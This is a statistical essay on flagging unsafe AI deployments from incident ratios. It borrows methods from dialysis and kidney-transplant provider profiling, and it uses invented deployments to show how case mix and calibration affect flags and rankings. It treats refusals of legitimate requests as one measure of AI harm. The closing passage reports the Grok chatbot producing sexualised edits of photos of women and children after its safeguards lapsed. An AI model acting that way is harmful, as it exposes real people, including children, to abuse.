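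### Deployments A and B, and services with millions of conversations

Suppose that the analyst has fitted the null to many deployments comparable to A and B, found a mean of zero at every size, and estimated τ as 0.3. The cut-offs are then

A: 1.645 × √(1 + 0.09 × 25) = 2.97

B: 1.645 × √(1 + 0.09 × 400) = 10.0

A's Z-score is 1.6 and B's is 6.0, so neither deployment gets a flag. Under the simple formula for Z, A would need 40 incidents to get a flag and has 33, while B would need 601 and has 520.

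When τ is known, the empirical null uses the same arithmetic as the total-variation test. The two differ when the market contains a few very dangerous deployments. Suppose one deployment in twenty had a true incident ratio of 3. An analyst who estimated the spread around 1 from all the deployments would get about 0.53 instead of 0.3, and a deployment of B's size would need a ratio of about 1.9 to be flagged. The empirical null would keep the cut-off close to 1.5.

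In terms of the incident ratio, the smoothed null flags a unit when

O/E > 1 + 1.645 × √(1/E + τ²)

As the expected count E grows, 1/E becomes negligible and the cut-off approaches 1 + 1.645τ, which is about 1.49 when τ = 0.3. The next table extends the example to larger services with the same mix of conversations as B. The last column shows roughly how many incidents above the expected number a service could have without being flagged.

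| Conversations | Expected incidents | Cut-off ratio, sharp null | Cut-off ratio, smoothed null | Unflagged excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130,000 (A) | 25 | 1.33 | 1.59 | 14 |
| 2 million (B) | 400 | 1.08 | 1.50 | 200 |
| 50 million | 10,000 | 1.02 | 1.49 | 4,900 |
| 1 billion | 200,000 | 1.004 | 1.49 | 98,700 |

Neither rule looks good at the bottom of the table. The sharp null would flag a service for being 0.4% worse than average, a difference that tiny errors in the expected count could produce. Under the smoothed null, the same service could have nearly 99,000 excess incidents without being flagged.

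More data can even make a flag less likely. A deployment whose true ratio is 1.4 has about a 22% chance of a flag at A's size, because luck may push its count over the limit. At B's size, the chance is about 4%, and with 10,000 expected incidents it is practically zero. For a true ratio of 1.6, the chance instead rises with size, from about a half to 94% and then to near certainty. For a service with tens of millions of conversations, luck hardly matters, and the rule flags ratios above the 95th percentile of the fitted distribution. The verdict then depends on how much the service's peers vary. The limit would be 1.16 if τ were 0.1 and 1.82 if it were 0.5.

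Real values of τ for AI deployments are unknown. In dialysis, the NQF worksheet reports a standard deviation of 0.28 for four-year mortality ratios across 6,971 facilities. That figure includes chance variation, so the true spread must be smaller, and the limit for a very large facility would be below 1.46.

The limit also relies on the normal curve more than the cut-off for a small unit does. When chance dominates, Z-scores are roughly normal whatever the distribution of the true ratios. For very large services, only the shape of that distribution matters, and it may well be skewed, since incident ratios can't fall below zero but have no maximum. If the logarithms of the true ratios were normal with a standard deviation of 0.3, a cut-off of 1.49 would flag about 9% of very large ordinary deployments instead of 5%. Xia and colleagues suggest transforming the measure or using a skewed null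 in such cases, but leave this to future work.

At standard computer precision, 1 − p rounds to exactly 1 once the Z-score passes about 8.2, so a program that applies the formula for Z literally will return infinity. Dialysis facilities rarely score that high, but B's cut-off is 10.0, so the program would wrongly flag a deployment of B's size that scored 9. Calculating Z from the upper tail of the normal curve avoids the error up to a Z-score of about 38, and beyond that the calculation needs logarithms.

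### Composite scores

So far each unit has had one kind of incident, but regulators often want to combine several measures. An empirical null helps by putting them on the same scale. Hartman and colleagues did this for American kidney transplant centres, using four measures: how often patients on the waiting list got a transplant, how often the centre accepted organs it was offered, and the rates of death and transplant failure within a year.

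The smoothed empirical null avoids size groups by fixing its mean at zero and setting the variance to 1 + φn, where n is the centre's effective size (for counts, the expected number of events). It estimates only the slope φ and the proportion of ordinary centres, using all the centres at once, and gives each centre its own central interval. The method needs only summary figures for each centre, which would suit AI regulators because providers may refuse to share conversations but agree to share observed and expected counts.

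The corrected score for each measure is the original Z-score divided by √(1 + φn). The composite is a weighted sum of these scores:

composite = Σ wₖZₖ / √(Σ Σ wₖwₗcₖₗ)

where wₖ is the weight of measure k and cₖₗ is the correlation between measures k and l. The denominator gives the composite a variance of 1 for an ordinary centre. The weights are smaller for measures that correlate strongly with others, so near-duplicates don't count twice. In the transplant data, the two measures of access had a correlation of 0.64 and the two measures of outcomes 0.73, while access and outcomes were almost unrelated.

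The correction cut the share of centres that the composite flagged as extremely poor from 26% to 4.2%. The older correction, which estimated the spread from every centre, flagged only 1.4%. The extra variation also differed between the measures, with a standard deviation on a logarithmic scale of about 0.37 for the transplant rate and 0.2 for deaths. Without the correction, the access measures would therefore have dominated the composite merely because centres differ more on them.

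Hartman and colleagues designed the composite to remove the incentive to turn away risky patients. It did not flag one centre that had high rates of death and transplant failure but accepted many organs and operated on many patients. An AI regulator could build a similar composite from harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests.

However, a good result on one measure can cancel out a bad result on another. With equal weights, a deployment three standard deviations worse than average on self-harm incidents and three better on refusals would get a composite score of zero. Keeping a separate flag for severe harms, as well as the composite score, would be safer.

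### What US regulators do now

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, supported the work of Xia and colleagues and asked for methods to assess several aspects of transplant care together. The University of Michigan centre where some of these statisticians work also prepares CMS's reports on individual dialysis facilities. Even so, those reports still test each facility against the average. CMS's *Guide to the Dialysis Facility Reports for FY 2024* (2023) describes a two-sided Poisson test of whether a facility's true mortality ratio differs from 1.00. The reports go to more than 8,000 facilities and to the state agencies that certify them.

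The guide deals with trivial differences at large facilities in another way. It warns that a small p-value does not show that a difference is important, and advises that a statistically significant ratio above 1.10 "likely reflects truly elevated mortality". A rule based on this advice would flag deployment B, whose ratio is 1.30, and pass A, whose excess is not significant. The rule's limit of 1.10 would stay the same if the market became more variable, whereas the smoothed null's limit would rise. But the rule does not allow for unrecorded differences between patients or users. With τ = 0.3, about 37% of very large deployments would have ratios above 1.10 even if they were all equally safe.

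CMS also publishes labels for patients. The Michigan centre's *Data Dictionary for Quarterly Dialysis Facility Care Compare* (2026), for the July 2026 release, lists the categories "Better, Worse Or As Expected" and 95% confidence limits for blood transfusions, and refers readers to a separate guide for the methodology. Xia and colleagues call one approach "currently adopted by CMS", but they use the phrase to introduce their model for expected deaths. Neither document shows whether CMS uses an empirical null for its public labels.

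CMS's use of the ratios is better documented. State inspectors have used the hospitalisation ratio, together with other criteria, to decide which dialysis facilities to visit first. According to the centre's *Report for the Standardized Hospitalization Ratio* (2016), the ratio had predicted which facilities inspectors would cite for violations. This is some evidence that such ratios carry information about the quality of care, despite unrecorded differences between patients. It also suggests that AI incident ratios could have a modest first use in choosing which deployments to inspect before anyone publishes a label.

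## What a flag says about the provider

The smoothed null changes how far above average a unit must be to get a flag, but it doesn't change the unit's incident ratio. If the expected count is wrong because nobody recorded what the users were like, calibration corrects neither the count nor the ratio.

Two more invented deployments, C and D, are the same size as B, each with an expected count of 400 incidents. C is as safe as the average deployment, but many of its users are in crisis, which the logs don't show, and they have 60% more incidents than the records predict. C therefore has 640 incidents. D has poor filters that make incidents 50% more likely, but its users are unusually easy to serve and would otherwise have 20% fewer incidents than predicted. D therefore has 400 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 480 incidents. The Z-scores are 12 for C and 4 for D. The test against the average flags both. The smoothed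 null, whose cut-off at this size is 10.0, flags only C, so the calibration removes D's flag, the only one that was deserved.

Better risk adjustment would have changed the ratios themselves. An analyst who knew about the users would have expected 640 incidents from C and 320 from D, giving ratios of 1.0 and 1.5. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996), in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, examined a similar correction in education. They compared the final exam results of 325 schools and colleges before and after adjusting for the grades students had on arrival. The correlation between the two was only 0.59, and some institutions with poor raw results did well after adjustment, which changing the threshold could not have revealed.

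Hartman and He (2025), in *Robust Privacy-Preserving Models for Cluster-Level Confounding*, point out the same limitation in the empirical null for transplant centres. Regulators can measure how the supply of donated organs differs between regions, but the existing method can only widen the null, not shift its mean for a centre in a region with few donors. The version for dialysis facilities does shift the mean, but only according to size. Hartman and He estimate the effect of the regional factors from published summary figures, correct for it, and widen the null only for what remains unmeasured. In their simulations, this method produced fewer false detections and more true ones than the older empirical null methods.

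### The uncontrolled share

The smoothed null as described so far treats all the ordinary spread between providers as beyond their control. Xia and colleagues also give a version for authorities that find this too generous. It splits the provider effect into two independent parts:

α = α₁ + α₂

Here α₁ is the quality of care, with variance (1 − λ)σα², and α₂ is everything outside the provider's control, with variance λσα². The uncontrolled share, λ, is therefore the proportion of the true variance between providers that they should not be held responsible for. The split assumes that quality and case mix are unrelated. This assumption fails if, for example, the best providers attract the most difficult users.

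The hypothesis under test is now that α₁ is zero, so that the provider's care is exactly average whatever its patients are like. If so, the adjusted mean of n patients consists of α₂ and the average of n noise terms, and its variance is λσα² + σw²/n. The Z-score divides the adjusted mean by σw/√n, so its variance under the hypothesis is

(λσα² + σw²/n) / (σw²/n) = 1 + λ·n·σα²/σw²

The null variance is 1 when λ = 0, which gives the test against the average, and the full variance of Z when λ = 1, which gives the total-variation test. For incident counts, it is 1 + λEτ². An analyst who has already fitted a null with variance s² doesn't need to refit it, because the new variance is approximately 1 − λ + λs².

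Whether deployment B gets a flag depends on λ. Its Z-score is 6.0. With τ = 0.3, its cut-off is 5.2 if λ is 0.25 and 7.2 if λ is 0.5, so the authority flags B only if it sets λ below about 0.34. A's score of 1.6 is below the cut-off at every value of λ.

B's incident logs can't be used to estimate λ, however many there are, because the outcomes depend on α₁ and α₂ only through their sum, which has variance σα² whatever the value of λ. Suppose that all the differences between deployments come from their safety in one market and from their users in another. If the spread is the same, both markets will produce the same distribution of incident counts. More data would give a more precise estimate of the spread, but no information about how to divide it between safety and users. Xia and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms. If experts express their uncertainty about λ as a probability distribution,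 the data will not change that distribution.

Evidence about λ therefore has to come from outside the incident counts, such as from replaying the same conversations through different models. In health care, this evidence has mostly been expert opinion. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter judged that many school and hospital outcomes depend more on outside factors than on anything the institution is accountable for. This suggests a high λ, although they were speaking of outcomes in general, not the spread that remains after good risk adjustment.

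Xia and colleagues mention that λ could also be chosen to flag as many providers as the authority can review. This is a reasonable way to plan inspections, but λ would then reflect the authority's capacity rather than the causes of harm. Changing the significance level would also match the number of flags to that capacity, without confusing what λ means.

The simulation of 2,000 providers also covered λ = 0.5 and λ = 0.75. Flagging rates at these values were between those of the sharp null and the full smoothed null, and rose somewhat with provider size. The table gives approximate rates for a provider in the middle of each size group, calculated from the simulation's settings.

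| λ | Small providers | Medium providers | Large providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 20.7% | 24.9% |
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 9.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.75 | 6.3% | 6.9% | 7.2% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The rise with size in the middle rows is not unfair if λ is right, because providers of exactly average quality then have a 5% chance of a flag at every size. But if an authority sets λ too low, it again flags larger deployments more often than smaller ones that are equally safe. For example, if it sets λ at 0.5 when all the spread comes from the users, and τ = 0.3, it will flag 9% of the deployments of A's size and 12% of those of B's size. If it sets λ at 1 when half the variance comes from safety, it excuses differences that the providers could have prevented.

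### What reliability measures

Health authorities often judge a quality measure by its inter-unit reliability, the proportion of the variance in providers' results that comes from true differences between providers. This equals the shrinkage factor R, σα² / (σα² + σw²/n), and also the squared correlation between a provider's measured result and its true effect. He and colleagues cite guidance that a measure's reliability should be at least 0.7. Readers can easily mistake a high value for proof that the measure picks up quality.

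The formula doesn't support that reading, because σα² includes the unrecorded differences between patients. Dialysis mortality had a reliability of 0.22 to 0.25 when He and colleagues used one year of data, and 0.53 when they used four. Pooling the years averaged out more of the noise but didn't separate the effects of poor care from those of having sicker patients. For AI deployments, differences in use alone could produce an excellent reliability score. With τ = 0.3, reliability is 0.69 at A's size and 0.97 at B's.

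Poor risk adjustment also raises reliability. Suppose that two thirds of the variance between deployments comes from how distressed their users are, and that an analyst measures and adjusts for this distress. The variance τ² then falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and reliability at A's size falls from 0.69 to 0.43. The adjusted measure is a much better guide to safety, but it falls further below the 0.7 guideline.

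A regulator would like to know how closely the results follow quality. The squared correlation between a provider's result and its quality is (1 − λ) times the inter-unit reliability. If λ is 0.8, the squared correlation is only 0.19 for a deployment of B's size, even though its reliability is nearly perfect.

A low value can also mislead, because a measure that barely distinguishes between ordinary providers may still pick out a few extreme ones. He and colleagues are mainly interested in finding those outliers. In their split-sample check on four years of dialysis deaths, with a 2.5% test, a facility flagged on one half of its patients had a 22% chance of being flagged on the other half. That is about nine times the rate expected by chance alone, so the flags do reflect something lasting about the facilities. But nearly four flags in five did not recur when the test had only half the data.

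### How much a flag reveals about quality

The probability that a flagged deployment is less safe than average depends on λ, as a simple model shows. In the model, deployments are so large that chance hardly affects their incident ratios. Each true ratio is 1 + q + c, where q is the contribution of the deployment's own safety and c is that of its unrecorded case mix. Both are normal with mean zero and independent of each other, with variances (1 − λ)τ² and λτ² respectively. Here λ is the true share of the variance τ² due to unrecorded case mix, which may differ from the value an authority chooses for its test.

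A smoothed null that treats the whole spread as ordinary flags the top 5% of deployments, those whose total excess, q + c, is above 1.645τ. Their average excess is 2.06τ, where 2.06 is the height of the standard normal curve at 1.645 (0.103) divided by 0.05. With τ = 0.3, a typical flagged deployment therefore has an incident ratio of about 1.62.

The next step is to ask how much of that excess comes from safety. For a deployment with a total excess of d, the standard result for two independent normal variables is that q has a mean of (1 − λ)d and a variance of λ(1 − λ)τ². The chance that q is above zero is then

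P(q > 0) = Φ( (d/τ) × √((1 − λ)/λ) )

where Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. If λ is 0.8, the square root is 0.5, so with d/τ = 2.06 the chance is Φ(1.03), or 85%.

"Less safe than average" is a weak description, since it applies to half of all deployments. A stricter test is whether the flagged deployment is among the least safe 5%, which by the same reasoning has probability Φ((2.06√(1 − λ) − 1.645)/√λ).

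| True λ | Chance of being less safe than average | Part of the 0.62 excess due to safety | Chance of being among the least safe 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.31 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 0.12 | 21% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 0.06 | 15% |

Even in the last row, a flag triples the chance that a deployment is among the least safe, but it is still a poor description of the deployment. With λ = 0.9, a flagged service has 62% more incidents than expected, and its own conduct typically accounts for only about 6 of those 62 percentage points. When λ reaches 1, all deployments in the model are equally safe, so a flag gives no information about quality.

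Chance weakens the evidence further for smaller deployments. For the same three values of λ, a typical flagged deployment of A's size has a 93%, 80% or 71% probability of being less safe than average. For very large deployments, the calibration doesn't improve these probabilities, because an authority that flagged the 5% with the highest raw ratios would choose the same ones.

### Outliers and reviews

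Defenders of the empirical null can reasonably reply that the method is meant to find providers outside the ordinary population, whereas the model above contains only ordinary ones. Hartman and He want to isolate treatment effects that are unusually far from the national norm, and they deliberately discount smaller differences in quality. Testing against the average instead can flag too many providers as unusual for anyone to investigate them usefully. When Hartman and colleagues tested the transplant rates of 212 kidney centres this way, with a two-sided 5% test, two thirds of the centres differed significantly from the average. Hartman and colleagues also found in simulations that the empirical null classified centres by quality of care more accurately than existing methods did.

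Whether most flags fall on outliers depends on how many outliers there are and how strict the test is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 large deployments have a true incident ratio of 3 because of dangerous design, and the other 950 are ordinary. A 5% test finds all 50 but also flags about 48 of the ordinary ones, so a flagged deployment is about as likely to be ordinary as dangerous. A 0.2% test still finds all 50 and flags only about two ordinary ones. So the defenders' argument is much stronger for a strict threshold and extreme outliers than for the 5% threshold in the dialysis study.

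The dialysis results suggest that only a minority of the flagged facilities were outliers. The smoothed null flagged 373 of the 6,363 facilities, 55 more than the 318 that a 5% test would flag if all of them were ordinary. If the fitted null is accurate in its upper tail, only about one flagged facility in six was an outlier, and the others were at the bad end of the normal range.

An outlier can also be extreme because of its users. Hartman and colleagues' formal model gives the unobserved factors a common variance, and in practice they use a normal curve for the null, so a centre too far out for that curve counts as having unusual care. This assumption is plausible for facilities that all treat kidney failure, but less plausible for AI deployments, which range from spreadsheet assistants to companions for lonely or suicidal people. A service built for people in crisis could lie far outside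 the null even if its developers designed it carefully.

The other part of the defence is that a flag only starts a review, and the reviewers can find out about the users. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter accept rankings on these terms, as screening tools that may identify candidates for further study but cannot give a definitive judgment. *Comparing dialysis centre mortality outcomes across Australia and New Zealand* treats mortality ratios the same way. It identified two centres with outlying mortality and said their ratios should prompt further examination. It also shows that an examination may not find the reason, because neither the recorded characteristics of patients nor the centres' compliance with clinical guidelines explained the differences in mortality.

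In the United States, the results have had more serious consequences than a review. According to the National Quality Forum, a public website for comparing facilities has shown the dialysis mortality ratio since 2001. *Models and methods for analysing clustered recurrent hospitalisations* lists financial penalties and, in rare cases, loss of accreditation among the possible results of poor outcomes, although such decisions may also involve other evidence.

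An authority also cannot be sure of keeping a screening result private. New York's health department developed its figures on deaths after heart surgery partly to help patients make better choices. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recount that the *New York Times* printed a league table of hospitals in December 1990, and that *Newsday* then made a freedom of information request for the death rates of individual surgeons. Those rates were published the following year, with the busier surgeons named. Hospitals also changed what they recorded. The share of patients reported to have congestive heart failure, which raises the expected number of deaths, rose from 1.7% in 1989 to 7.6% in 1991.

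A public label therefore needs a stricter threshold than a review, much as the cardiac audits separate alarms from alerts. *Bayes rules for optimally using Bayesian hierarchical regression models in provider profiling* shows how much the classification of hospitals from the same mortality data depends on the penalties for the two kinds of error. With equal penalties for false flags and missed hospitals, the analysis classified three hospitals as having unacceptably high mortality. When the penalty for a false flag was twice that for a miss, it classified one or two. When the penalty for a miss was twice that for a false flag, it classified between four and eight, depending on how the penalty grew with the size of the error.

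In the last row of the table above, a flagged deployment has a 15% chance of being among the least safe 5%. By the same reasoning, acting on the flag is worthwhile if missing such a deployment would be at least 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as bad as acting against one outside that group. That is easy to accept if the action is a confidential inspection, but much harder if it is a public warning.

### Ranking

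Any set of scores can be sorted, and a regulator that publishes calibrated scores should expect someone to publish a ranking. The calibrated score is the Z-score divided by the standard deviation of its fitted null. If the fitted mean is zero, it can be written as

calibrated score = (O/E − 1) / √(1/E + τ²)

Units of the same size keep their order, but units of different sizes can change order. The table uses three invented deployments and τ = 0.3. The last column is the shrunken estimate, which is the best guess at the true ratio if the true ratios are normally distributed.

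| Deployment | Expected | Observed | Incident ratio | Z-score | Calibrated score | Shrunken ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 4 | 7 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| Medium | 25 | 40 | 1.60 | 3.0 | 1.66 | 1.42 |
| Large | 400 | 588 | 1.47 | 9.4 | 1.55 | 1.46 |

The small deployment ranks worst by incident ratio, the large one by Z-score, and the medium one by calibrated score. The smoothed null flags only the medium one, although the large one probably has a higher true ratio. The test is working as intended, because a calibrated score measures how surprising a deployment's result would be for an ordinary deployment of its size. Readers of a league table would mistake the score for a measure of how harmful the deployment is.

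Calibration also leaves the case-mix error in the ranking. C, which serves users in crisis, has a calibrated score of 1.97, while D, which has poor filters, has 0.66. Ranking by any column in the table would put C below D.

Health and education statisticians have mostly worried about another problem, that chance makes ranks unstable. Tu and Gilthorpe (2007), in *The most dangerous hospital or the most dangerous equation?*, responded to a national newspaper that had named the English hospitals with the highest and lowest mortality. They re-analysed the mortality ratios for 152 hospital trusts and found that, as statistical theory predicts, the ratios varied more among small trusts than among large ones. Raw ratios therefore tend to put small institutions at both ends of a league table.

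Even large real differences between providers don't guarantee a reliable ranking. Marshall and Spiegelhalter (1998), in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics*, studied 52 British fertility clinics whose adjusted live birth rates ran from about 5% to 24% per treatment cycle. Eighteen clinics differed significantly from the national average. To measure how uncertain the ranks were, they drew a plausible true rate for each clinic 10,000 times and ranked the clinics each time. They could confidently place only one clinic in the bottom quarter. A clinic in Sheffield fell 22 places in a year, although the drop in its birth rate was not statistically significant.

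Even with better measurement of the intake, many providers may be too similar to tell apart. After Goldstein and Spiegelhalter adjusted exam results for earlier grades, about two thirds of all possible pairs of schools were still too close to separate. They also discuss a finding that 46% of New York's heart surgeons moved from one half of the ranking to the other within a year. They thought this was inevitable when ranking people who perform about equally well, whereas others had taken it as a sign of poor risk adjustment.

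Dialysis facilities are the closest match to the data used for the smoothed null, and their ranks are no steadier. *Ranking USRDS Provider-Specific SMRs from 1998-2001* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2004) found that ranks based on a single year performed poorly and that combining the years improved them substantially. It also found that ranks based on raw ratios or on tests against the average were far from optimal.

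In *Invidious Comparisons*, Gu and Koenker (2020) used deaths at 3,230 facilities between 2004 and 2006 to estimate how many of the facilities that look worst really are. They selected the apparent worst 4% by seven rules, including raw ratios, p-values and several forms of shrinkage. Under every rule, they estimated that 52% to 55% of the selected facilities did not truly belong in the worst 4%. The choice of rule can matter more when units differ widely in precision. When they selected the worst 1% in a simulation based on teachers in Los Angeles, 63% of the selections were wrong under p-value ranking, compared with about 28% under simple shrinkage.

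Gu and Koenker also graded the facilities from A to F in successive three-year periods, using the same proportions as the official star ratings. Only a third of the facilities with an F kept it in the next period. Another third moved up to a C, and about one in ten moved up to an A or a B. Some facilities may have improved, but one would expect much of this movement from noisy measurements.

All these studies define an error as a wrong placement by true mortality, birth rate or exam result, so they don't count the additional mistakes caused by unrecorded case mix. For the largest AI services, unrecorded case mix would cause more mistakes than chance. With 10,000 expected incidents, chance moves an incident ratio by only about 0.01, so a ranking could stay almost the same from one quarter to the next if the users did too. A regulator might mistake this stability for accuracy.

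Under the model with q and c, such a ranking could be a poor guide to safety. Of two very large deployments picked at random, the one with the higher incident ratio is also the less safe one 75% of the time if λ is 0.5, 65% if it is 0.8 and 60% if it is 0.9. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

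## When case mix depends on the provider

The percentages at the end of the last section depend on the assumption that a deployment's safety is unrelated to the kind of users it has. Xia and colleagues assume the same when they split the provider effect into quality and everything else. But providers and users partly choose each other, so safety and case mix may well be linked.

As before, a deployment's true incident ratio is 1 + q + c, where q is positive for less safe deployments and c is positive for those whose unrecorded case mix is harder to serve safely. If the two are independent, their correlation ρ is zero. In general, the variance of the true ratios is

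τ² = σq² + σc² + 2ρσqσc

where σq and σc are the standard deviations of the two parts. The last term belongs to safety and case mix jointly, so unless it is zero, λ cannot divide the variance between them.

The correlation ρ is negative if the safest providers attract the hardest cases, as a hospital with a good reputation might. Good safety and difficult users then offset each other, so the incident ratios cluster around 1 even though the deployments differ in safety. If careless providers attract the hardest cases, ρ is positive and the ratios spread out. The smoothed null counts the extra spread as ordinary variation, which raises its limit.

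The table compares three invented markets in which σq and σc are both 0.2 and the deployments are so large that chance hardly matters. For a deployment of average safety, q is zero and the ratio varies only with c, whose variance is then σc²(1 − ρ²). The "average-safety limit" gives such a deployment a 5% chance of being flagged. The last two columns show how often each limit flags a deployment whose own poor safety adds 0.4 to its ratio.

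| Who attracts harder users | Smoothed null's limit | Average-safety limit | Caught by smoothed null | Caught by average-safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer providers (ρ = −0.5) | 1.33 | 1.28 | 23% | 31% |
| Neither (ρ = 0) | 1.47 | 1.33 | 37% | 64% |
| Careless providers (ρ = 0.5) | 1.57 | 1.28 | 57% | 97% |

When safer providers attract harder users, both limits miss most of the unsafe deployments, because their easier users keep incident counts low. If careless providers attract the harder users instead, unsafe deployments stand out clearly in the counts, but the smoothed null still misses 43% of them. Its limit is too high partly because careless providers serve the users most likely to come to harm. Nobody can calculate the average-safety limit from incident counts, because they contain no more information about ρ than about λ.

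In one simulation, Hartman and He gave quality and unobserved factors a correlation of 0.71 among ordinary centres. Their method kept false flags under control and still found the outliers, which is good evidence that an empirical null can pick out extreme units even when the premise fails. But the simulation counted all ordinary variation in quality as acceptable, so it doesn't show that the method can separate poor care from a difficult intake.

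### Comparing users of the same provider

Recorded characteristics raise a similar problem, because to calculate an expected count the analyst has to estimate how much each characteristic adds to the risk, and can wrongly attribute risk caused by a provider's carelessness to the characteristics of its users. Xia and colleagues point out that random-effects analyses assume provider effects are independent of patient characteristics, a condition "rarely met or noted".

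Suppose a careful deployment and a careless one each handle a million conversations. Teenagers account for 10% of the conversations at the careful deployment and 50% at the careless one. At both, a teenager's conversation is twice as likely as an adult's to produce an incident. The careful deployment has 1 incident per 10,000 adult conversations, while the careless one has 1.5 because its filters are weak. In total, the careful deployment has 110 incidents and the careless one has 225.

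An analyst who pools all the conversations will conclude that teenagers have 2.4 times the risk of adults, because most of the teenagers use the careless deployment. The incident ratios are then 0.82 for the careful deployment and 1.12 for the careless one, so the careless one looks 37% riskier. If the analyst instead estimates the effect of age by comparing teenagers and adults at the same deployment, the ratios are 0.78 and 1.16, which restores the true difference of 50%.

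A regression can keep the two comparisons apart:

outcome = μ + α + βw(X − X̄) + βbX̄ + ε

X is a characteristic of one patient or user, and X̄ is its average at that provider. The within-provider coefficient, βw, measures how outcomes vary with X among people at the same provider, and the between-provider coefficient, βb, measures how average outcomes vary with X̄ across providers. If the two are equal, adjusting for each person's own X is enough. If they differ, X̄ is still associated with outcomes after that adjustment.

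In the invented example, deployments with more teenagers have more incidents than the doubled risk accounts for. Adjusting for each deployment's share of teenagers as well would give both deployments a ratio of 1.00 and hide the weak filters. That adjustment would be right only if the excess came from something unrecorded about the users. An analyst can't tell from the data whether it did, because quality that varies with the average patient and unobserved circumstances that vary with the average patient are exactly the same term in Hartman and He's algebra.

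### Higher mortality where more patients are Black

Dialysis is a real example. In *Risk Adjustment and the Assessment of Disparities in Dialysis Mortality Outcomes*, Kalbfleisch, Wolfe and colleagues calculated mortality ratios for 5,920 American facilities in 2010 and sorted the facilities into ten groups by their share of Black patients. Black dialysis patients survive longer on average than other patients, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. Without adjustment for race, the group with the highest share of Black patients had a mortality ratio of 0.93 and so seemed better than average.

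The study then adjusted for race using differences between patients at the same facility, and the ratio for this group rose to 1.06. The observed number of deaths stayed the same, but the expected number fell by about 12%. Mortality at these facilities was higher than expected for both Black and non-Black patients. As the share of Black patients rose, the mortality ratio increased more for non-Black patients than for Black patients.

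One reading is that these facilities serve more disadvantaged patients. Their patients lived in postal areas where the median household income averaged $39,000, compared with $50,000 elsewhere, and limited access to health care may have left them with more chronic illness. A regulator that penalised the facilities would take money from places that already have too little. Hartman and He give the same warning about transplant centres in disadvantaged regions. On this reading, it is fair to adjust for the makeup of the whole facility.

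The other reading is that the facilities provide worse care, perhaps because they receive fewer resources. Excess deaths among both groups of patients fit this reading, although neighbours of different races may also share a poor environment. Kalbfleisch and colleagues adjusted for the socioeconomic status of patients' postal areas, and the results for race barely changed. *Using Machine Learning to Identify Geographic and Socioeconomic Disparities*, which groups dialysis facilities using Medicare and census data, also gives this reading some support. The group with higher mortality did worse on how thoroughly dialysis cleaned the blood, control of anaemia and the type of access to patients' blood vessels. Those measures also depend partly on the patients, so the question remains open.

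Adjusting for each patient's race within facilities revealed the disparity. Adjusting for each facility's share of Black patients as well would hide it again by bringing the group's ratio close to 1.00. It is better to publish the ratio that shows the disparity and debate who is responsible separately, because even if the facilities are not at fault, their patients are dying at a higher rate than similar patients elsewhere.

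Flags on individual facilities would hardly reveal such a pattern. Dialysis mortality ratios have a reported standard deviation of 0.28, so a rule that flags 5% of ordinary facilities would flag only about 8% of a group whose average ratio was 1.06. A regulator has to compare groups to find a 6% excess spread over 592 facilities. The same would be true if AI services for teenagers, or for speakers of one language, were all slightly less safe than the rest.

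### Donor supply and transplant centres

The case for adjustment is stronger for transplant centres, which have little control over how many organs become available nearby. Hartman and He applied their method to how quickly American kidney programmes gave transplants to patients on their waiting lists between July 2019 and June 2021. They measured donor supply as the number of eligible donors per waiting patient in each centre's donation area, and widened the null to allow for unmeasured factors such as disruption from COVID-19.

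A centre with ten more donors per 100 waiting patients in its area should perform an estimated 56% more transplants. The correction removed the flag from 79% of the centres previously flagged as poor performers and added one to seven others. Some centres in areas with plentiful organs had seemed to perform transplants quickly but were slow given that supply.

The 79% reflects both the adjustment for donor supply and the wider null, so it doesn't show how much donor supply alone explained. It also doesn't prove that the original flags were wrong, since no one knows the centres' true quality, although Hartman and He suspect that many were. The seven new flags are perhaps better evidence of the adjustment's effect, because widening a null can only remove flags, whereas a better expected count can also flag a centre that had been benefiting from its location.

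Even donor supply is partly within a centre's control. Centres decide which patients to put on their waiting lists, and a centre that accepts many patients lowers the number of donors per patient in its area. That lower ratio reduces the number of transplants the centre is expected to perform.

### What AI providers choose

AI providers probably have much more influence over whom they serve than dialysis facilities do, and they can change their case mix overnight by changing a product. Most parts of the case mix depend on both the provider and other people.

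| Part of the case mix | What the provider chooses | What it does not choose |
|---|---|---|
| Age | The age limit and how strictly to check it | How many children lie about their age |
| Purpose | Whether to market a tutor, a companion or an office tool | Which users confide in an office tool when they are in distress |
| Misuse | Which requests to refuse and which users to ban | How many people attempt misuse, including those whom rivals have banned |
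| Agents' tasks | Which accounts, files and payments an agent may touch without approval | The tasks and systems that customers bring |

The division between choice and circumstance also depends on the unit being assessed. A company that runs a companion app chooses its own advertising, while the developer that supplies the model chooses only its terms of sale and how firmly to enforce them. The app's mix of users can therefore result from the company's choices while being outside the developer's control.

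Timing also matters when choosing what to adjust for. Xia and colleagues caution against careless adjustment for illnesses that appear after a patient joins a facility, since these may result from the treatment. The AI equivalent would be adjusting for how distressed users are late in a conversation, when the chatbot's own replies may have upset them. Similarly, adjusting for the number of payments an agent made would excuse a provider that let it pay without asking. It is safer to adjust for what users bring to their first contact, although advertising and age checks have already influenced who arrives.

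### Requests for sexualised images from Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of how quickly a provider's decisions can change its case mix. In late December 2025, people on the social network X, which xAI owned, began asking Grok's public account to undress women and children in photographs. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, links the requests to a new image-editing feature and quotes a post from the Grok account about "lapses in safeguards".

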